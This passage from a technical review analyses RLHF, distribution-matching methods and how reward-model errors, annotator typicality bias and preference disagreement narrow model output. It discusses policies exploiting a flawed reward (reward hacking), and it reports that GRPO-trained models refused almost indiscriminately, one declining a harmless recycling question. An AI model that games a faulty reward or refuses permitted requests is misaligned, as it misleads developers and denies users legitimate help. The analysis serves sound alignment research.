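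Haldar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions and with the settings they recommend, repeated training concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest reward. Each round restricts the reference policy to responses that score above the previous round's average. With the proxy in the running example, the reference average is 0.803, so the first round keeps A, B and D. The average then rises to 1.0025, just above the scores of A and B, and the second round keeps only D. Changing the divergence in f-GRPO therefore doesn't produce a policy that matches a spread-out target.

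### Accuracy and diversity

Zhu et al. and Liu et al. trained models on mathematics and programming problems, using rewards from a program that checks the answers. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter models. Accuracy is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the Codeforces rating measures skill in competitive programming. Liu et al. report the diversity scores, which a language model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5.

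| | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics accuracy | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,403 | 1,314 | 1,549 | 1,646 |
| Diversity | 1.15 | 1.21 | 2.64 | 3.93 |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 48.4% in mathematics, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. FlowRL's often-quoted ten-point lead over GRPO comes from this model, and the lead is only three points at 7 billion parameters. The GRPO run also looks weak, since the larger model's score on Minerva, one of the six benchmarks, fell from 27.0% before any training to 19.0% after GRPO.

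*Beyond Mode Collapse*, by contrast, found that FlowRL scored lower than GRPO, averaging 40.2% on six mathematics benchmarks compared with 42.5%. The comparison used a model already specialised in mathematics.

GFlowRL's lead over GRPO shrank on stronger models, from 8.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter model to 2.5 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 1.0 with a 235-billion-parameter model. On the largest model, GFlowRL trained for only 30 steps and GRPO for 100. The 7-billion-parameter results for PPO, GRPO and FlowRL are identical in the two papers, so Liu and colleagues' comparison isn't an independent replication.

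Implementation details also had large effects. FlowRL reweights older samples to account for changes in the policy since it produced them. Without this correction, its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. Removing GFlowRL's limit on extreme values in its loss lowered its score by 3.9 points. So distribution matching can't account for all of the gains over GRPO.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* tests its method mainly on optimisation problems such as finding short routes. A program checks each solution and scores its quality relative to a standard solver's solution, with invalid solutions scoring zero. On the version with images, average quality was 38.4% for GRPO, 38.9% for FlowRL and 43.1% for the new method. On the text version, it was 40.1% for GRPO and 43.9% for the new method. In mathematics, the new method averaged 44.5%, two points above GRPO.

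However, training on the matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, almost exactly the same as GRPO, and a version that used Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6%. The gain appeared only when the researchers combined the squared-error term with GRPO. The combined method also had lower entropy than GRPO, so its output was less random. GRPO's answers had shrunk to fewer than 200 tokens, compared with about 400 for the combined method, and preventing this shortening may explain part of the improvement. The paper's main results include no direct count of distinct solutions.

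Haldar and colleagues tested f-GRPO by training mathematics models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three datasets. They tried six divergences in each setting, and f-GRPO had a better average rank than GRPO in 30 of the 36 comparisons. The differences in accuracy were often small. With the smaller model on one dataset, GRPO scored 60.6% on MATH500 and the six versions of f-GRPO between 61.2% and 61.9%. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether f-GRPO preserves variety.

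### Getting the order right or getting the sizes right

All the mathematics and code results depend on rewards that a program can check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that such rewards allow much longer optimisation than preference models, which are prone to reward hacking. Matching also requires the reward to have a property that a correct-or-incorrect check easily provides but a preference model may not.

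Maximising reward with no penalty only requires the reward model to score the best response highest. Matching also requires the sizes of the scores to be right, because the scores determine each response's share of the probability. The table compares the two methods on five sets of scores, with matching at β = 0.25.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | True reward when maximising | True reward when matching |
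|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, −1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5 (half the correct size) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5, 1, 0, −1 (A too high) | 1.00 | 1.00, but B disappears |
| 1, 1, 0, 1.1 (D slightly ahead) | −1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1, 1, 0, 3 (D far ahead) | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Matching tolerates a small error at the top much better than maximising does. If D's score leads A's by 0.1, D's odds against A are multiplied by only 1.5, and D was rare to begin with, but a lead of 2 makes D the usual answer. Matching can also lose variety even when the reward ranks the answers correctly, as in the third row, where an exaggerated score for A eliminates an equally good answer.

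To judge whether a reward model is suitable for matching, developers therefore need to check its calibration as well as its ranking accuracy.

Rescaling rewards within each group, as FlowRL does, discards much of the information in the sizes of the scores, even if the scores were well calibrated. Suppose half the responses in a group score 0.50 and the other half 0.51. After rescaling, the scores become −1 and 1, exactly as if they had started at 0 and 1. This does no harm when the only possible rewards are 0 for wrong and 1 for right. With a learned preference reward, it can turn a meaningless difference of 0.01 into a strong preference.

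### Does matching resist reward hacking?

If a matching method does better than ordinary training on a flawed reward, the cause could be the divergence, a softer target or less optimisation. The choice of divergence doesn't help if the policy reaches its target, because all divergences lead to the same faulty distribution. If the policy can't reach the target, a mass-covering divergence may make matters worse. Forward KL heavily penalises a policy for leaving out an answer that is likely under the target, even if the answer is bad and the reward overrates it.

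FlowRL and GFlowRL minimise reverse KL, as training with a KL penalty already does. Haldar and colleagues show that idealised GRPO with such a penalty converges to the reference policy multiplied by exp(standardised reward/β). This makes it a form of distribution matching too, so the usual contrast between matching and maximising methods is partly a difference in target and settings.

A softer target helps because D stays rare in the proxy's tilted target at β = 1. But an ordinary KL penalty with the same β gives the same protection.

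A method that takes fewer effective optimisation steps can also appear resistant to reward errors, because training may stop before the policy exploits them. To separate this from a real advantage, researchers would have to compare the true reward of policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The main results for FlowRL, GFlowRL and *Beyond Mode Collapse* compare performance after training, without equalising KL. They also use rule-checked rewards, so even a comparison at equal KL would provide little evidence about preference-model errors.

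Training with a KL penalty matches a tilted target, while training without one maximises the reward. The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal KL. The penalty didn't improve the gold score, so the softer target's only benefit in these experiments was less optimisation. They tested only reverse KL.

Haldar and colleagues ran the most direct test with a learned reward, training models to refuse harmful requests. The models trained with GRPO refused almost indiscriminately, and one declined to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. The researchers also tested f-HAL, which combines f-GRPO with direct training on preference pairs. Each score below is the average of robustness to harmful prompts and general usefulness, and the ranges cover six divergences.

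| Training signal | 7B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| Learned reward, f-GRPO | 37.0–54.6 | 26.8–35.0 |
| Preference pairs only | 51.2–66.1 | 40.7–57.1 |
| Both, f-HAL | 53.3–66.3 | 41.2–55.4 |

Changing GRPO's loss helped in most cases, but adding preference pairs helped more consistently. f-HAL scored higher than f-GRPO for every divergence at both model sizes, but it scored higher than training on preference pairs alone in only six of twelve cases. Most of the protection against the faulty reward model therefore seems to come from the preference pairs, which gave the policy evidence that didn't depend on that model.

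## How reward errors and mode-seeking act together

Even a reward model that separates good responses from bad ones almost perfectly can have small errors that determine which good responses a policy gives. When β is small, the target distribution turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, whether the differences in reward reflect quality or error.

### Random errors break ties

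Suppose each prompt has two responses that are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy. A reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 0.28 and exceeds 0.19 on half of all prompts. By the odds formula, a gap of 0.19 at β = 0.1 gives the higher-scoring response 87% of the pair's combined probability. Reward error alone therefore gives one response at least 87% on half of all prompts, and more than 99% on one prompt in ten. At β = 1, a gap of 0.19 would give it only 55%.

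Ranking accuracy can't reveal this, because pairs of equal quality have no correct order. The same reward model would misrank only about 1 in 5,000 pairs with a true quality gap of 1.

Sampling more responses doesn't average out the error, because the reward model gives a response the same score every time. Averaging the scores of several reward models helps when their errors are independent. With five models, the 87% falls to 70%.

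The more equally good responses there are, the more the reward model overrates the top scorer. It does so by 0.11 on average with two responses, 0.31 with ten, and 0.50 with a hundred. With very many, no single response necessarily dominates, but the policy's output still shifts towards the overrated ones. The average error of its responses approaches s²/β, where s is the standard deviation of the errors. This limit is 0.4 here, and a developer would see it as a rise in reward, though the responses are no better.

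### Annotators who favour familiar text

Unlike random errors, which favour different responses in different reward models, a bias that annotators share consistently favours the same kind of response. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators prefer familiar, predictable text, a preference they call typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people like what they have met before and tend to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process.

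They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under the reference policy, and model the proxy reward as

r̂(y) = r(y) + α · log π₀(y) + a constant for the prompt,

where α is the strength of the bias. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the middle term into π₀(y)^(α/β). The tilted target already contains one factor of π₀(y), so it becomes

q(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β).

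Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and two equally good responses with reference odds of 4 to 1 end up at 16 to 1, whereas an unbiased reward would have left them at 4 to 1.

Typicality bias also penalises rare bad responses. In the running example at β = 0.25, the faulty proxy makes D 79% of the output. Adding a typicality bias of α = 0.25 would cut that to about 1%, because D is 400 times rarer than A under the reference policy. The proxy's error and the typicality bias partly cancel, so removing only the bias could make the policy worse.

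To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The more typical one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with a fitted α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since one correct answer can be clearer or better organised than another.

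These values of α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, a fitted value of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.1 the power is then 1.06, not 6.7, and odds of 4 to 1 become 4.3 to 1 instead of more than 10,000 to 1. The bias is well supported, but its measured size implies much less sharpening of long responses than the unconverted values would.

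On four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more likely one 54% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons don't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a related error, in which reward models may favour the style of model families common in their training data, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators wouldn't remove typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve it. It also found that some models produce more varied output than the target they should match, so narrow output is not inevitable.

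### How much diversity preference training removes

Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Their measure was the average difference in meaning between responses, with a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

The larger fall, of almost 25 points, came before the model had seen any preference data, so typicality bias in preference labels can't explain it. That bias may explain some of the fall under DPO, but so could a small β or random errors in the labels.

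Their remedy, verbalized sampling, does not change the model's weights. The user asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for ordinary prompts. In creative writing generally, it made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers at once. Human raters scored the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list, and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities accounted for most of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had little benefit on simple questions with many valid answers. With 50 answers from GPT-4o, the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached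 68.6% coverage, and the same kind of prompt without probabilities reached 68.1%. A different prompt that asked for all the answers reached 89.8%.

### When people disagree

An error-free reward can also narrow the output. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, and the reference policy gives both equally often. The Bradley–Terry model turns the 60/40 split into a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.405. The tilted target raises the odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the 60/40 split, but at β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the split becomes about 98/2.

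In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for cases where a policy almost never gives the response that a minority prefers. They attribute it to an unbalanced reference policy, which can cause it even at β = 1. At that setting, the trained policy's odds of giving one response rather than another equal the reference policy's odds times the odds that people prefer it. If 40% of people prefer a response and the reference policy gives it 99% of the time, the trained policy still gives it 98.5% of the time, and gives the response that the majority prefers only 1.5% of the time.

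To see how often this might happen, they sampled pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One response in a pair was often vastly more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect differences in length are responsible, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. If so, the figures overstate the loss of opinions, because although any particular long answer is very unlikely, many long answers express the same view and their probabilities add up.

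### Matching preferences directly

Xiao and colleagues propose a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)), so that a 60/40 preference always produces 60/40 output. They ask which penalty leads to that policy. If the objective is the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), then at the optimum the derivative of π · R(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π,

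and the two constants do not affect the best policy. The penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, and the reference policy drops out.

In the running example, nothing then offsets the proxy's inflated score for D. Preference matching produces D 76% of the time, the same share as when it matches within a group of samples.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way similarly produced unnatural text, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, and it is usually low for natural text. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and that the reward model may not score the meaningless ones reliably.

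Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty to the rest. This brought the policy closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, by 29% for Llama 2 and 41% for the smaller model. But the measure compares the policy with the reward model, not with people's preferences, so a policy that copied the reward model's errors exactly would get a perfect score.

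It also isn't obvious that a policy should reproduce disagreement. If 60% of people want one answer and 40% want another, always giving the majority answer satisfies 60% of them, while a 60/40 mixture satisfies 52% on average. Xiao and colleagues want a policy to match the split in preferences only for questions without a single correct answer.

### Distortion: what comparisons leave out

Always giving the majority answer can be a poor choice if the minority cares much more. Suppose each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of two responses. For 60% of people, the first is worth 0.3 and the second 0. For the other 40%, the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The majority prefers the first response, but the second has the higher average utility, 0.40 compared with 0.18.

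People choose one response over another with probability σ(κ · utility gap), where κ sets how reliably they pick the one they like more. At κ = 10, the first response wins 57% of comparisons even though it is worse, so a single Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward. A policy that always gives this response scores 0.18, while one that matches the 57/43 split scores 0.27. The broader policy limits the damage from the wrong ranking in this case because it still gives the better response 43% of the time.

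In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the worst cases of this kind. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. The narrow policy in the example has a distortion of 2.2. They prove that if each person contributes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about κ/2. So at κ = 10, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average utility.

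For RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, the worst case is at least about κ when there is no limit on the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in κ. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the worst case at about κ/2. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats in head-to-head comparisons.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the preference data and that of the reference policy. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. If the log-ratio between the two distributions is bounded by B, then in one representative setting the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards grows roughly as κ · B. When the distributions match, the distortion is of order κ, which no method can improve on by more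 than a constant factor.

The exponential result still holds for badly mismatched data, but mismatch becomes the main problem to fix. This agrees with the coverage results, in which errors grow as a policy moves towards responses that the data represent poorly. Even perfect coverage leaves a distortion of order κ, because one comparison shows which response a person prefers but gives little information about how strongly they prefer it.

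### Accurate or inaccurate, narrow or broad

The table uses the running example. The narrow policy always gives a top-scoring answer, and the broad policy is the tilted target at β = 1.

| | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reward | Always A (or always B); true reward 1.00 | A and B 46% each, C 8%; true reward 0.92 |
| Inaccurate reward | Always D; true reward −1.00 | A and B 45% each, C 8%, D 0.8%; true reward 0.90 |

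On a given prompt, the narrow policy is either entirely right or entirely wrong, while the broad policy produces a mix of good and bad responses. Compared with the broad policy, the narrow policy's true reward is 0.08 higher when the reward model is accurate and 1.90 lower when it is inaccurate. The narrow policy therefore has the higher average true reward if the reward model makes an error like this on fewer than about 4% of prompts.

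The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to find. A tester can see that the narrow policy answers D from one sample. A tester who drew fifty samples from the broad policy would miss D about two times in three, but a service that used that policy to answer this prompt a million times would give D about 8,400 times.

Breadth alone is not enough, since the preference-matching policy is also broad and usually gives D.

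### The case for narrow output

If a user wants one answer and A is as good as B, they lose nothing when B never appears. Spreading probability can lower quality, because a mass-covering fit may include poor responses that lie between good ones, such as the greeting "Good sir". *SAGE* (2026) notes a similar trade-off in work on reasoning models. Weakening the KL penalty or changing its form can help models solve more problems over many attempts, but it often leads to reward hacking or lowers first-attempt accuracy.

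The argument for narrowness depends on the reward being right about the responses that remain. The toy case from Dymetman, in which a low β favours the narrower of two policies, follows from a general condition. With rewards of 0 and 1, the narrower policy has the better objective whenever

β < (extra share of accepted answers) / (extra KL divergence from the reference).

The extra share counts every answer the checker accepts, including wrong ones. If a policy raises its acceptance rate by five points purely by giving wrong answers that pass the check, it satisfies the inequality as easily as a policy that has become more accurate, but it has lost variety without giving more correct answers.

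### What each remedy needs from the reward

The remedies for narrow output rely on different parts of the reward, so the same error can be harmless under one and serious under another. The table applies several of these remedies to the faulty proxy. The threshold method is MARA, which gives the same weight to every response above a chosen score, here 0.5. Conditional preference matching uses a reference-probability threshold of 1%.

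| Target for the faulty proxy | Probability of D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted target, β = 1 | 0.8% | 0.90 |
| Tilted target, β = 0.25 | 79% | −0.58 |
| Threshold method, β = 1 | 31% | 0.31 |
| Threshold method, β = 0.25 | 33% | 0.33 |
| Preference matching | 76% | −0.55 |
| Conditional preference matching | 0.3% | 0.84 |

The threshold method handles small errors well. If the two equally good responses from the tie-breaking example both have a true reward of 1, then with errors of 0.2 both score above 0.5 on about 99% of prompts and get equal probability. The ordinary target at β = 0.1 usually favours one of them heavily. The threshold method also cancels typicality bias among the responses that pass, because the reference probabilities no longer affect their relative weights.

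For the same reason, one large error does more damage under the threshold method at β = 1. D passes the threshold, so the method raises its probability to match A's and B's, however rare D was before. At β = 0.25, the threshold method is better because it ignores how far D's score exceeds the threshold. Errors near the threshold also matter more, because a response whose true reward is exactly 0.5 would pass or fail by chance.

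Preference matching needs reward gaps that reproduce how often people actually prefer one response to another, including for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Its conditional version needs this only for the more common responses, so it keeps D rare.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys remedies that change the training data. One of them, DivPO, keeps responses that are both rare and high in quality. It shares the threshold method's weakness because it would keep an overrated rare response like D. Spectrum Tuning trains on varied sets of valid outputs, so it depends more on the choice of those outputs than on a reward model. Verbalized sampling uses no reward, but it can't correct errors left in the model by earlier training.

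### Do experiments separate the two problems?

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, come close to testing how narrowness affects quality. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO, DPO and two other preference methods, each starting from the same fine-tuned model. They measured factual accuracy, safety and, using 16 responses per prompt, diversity. The combined diversity score was similar across methods, but its component based on differences in meaning was generally lower than the starting model's.

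Their PPO runs all used one reward model, so they can't show whether a worse reward does more harm to a narrower policy. Gao and colleagues varied the reward model and the amount of optimisation, but they measured the gold score rather than variety. GX-Chen and colleagues varied the breadth of the target but not the accuracy of the reward. None of these experiments varies reward accuracy and breadth independently.

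A direct test would train policies on several reward models of known accuracy, using both narrow and broad targets for each, and compare the gold score and the number of distinct good answers at the same KL divergence. According to the odds formula, random errors of 0.2 should reduce variety only slightly at β = 1 but greatly at β = 0.1, even though the reward model's ranking accuracy is the same in both cases.
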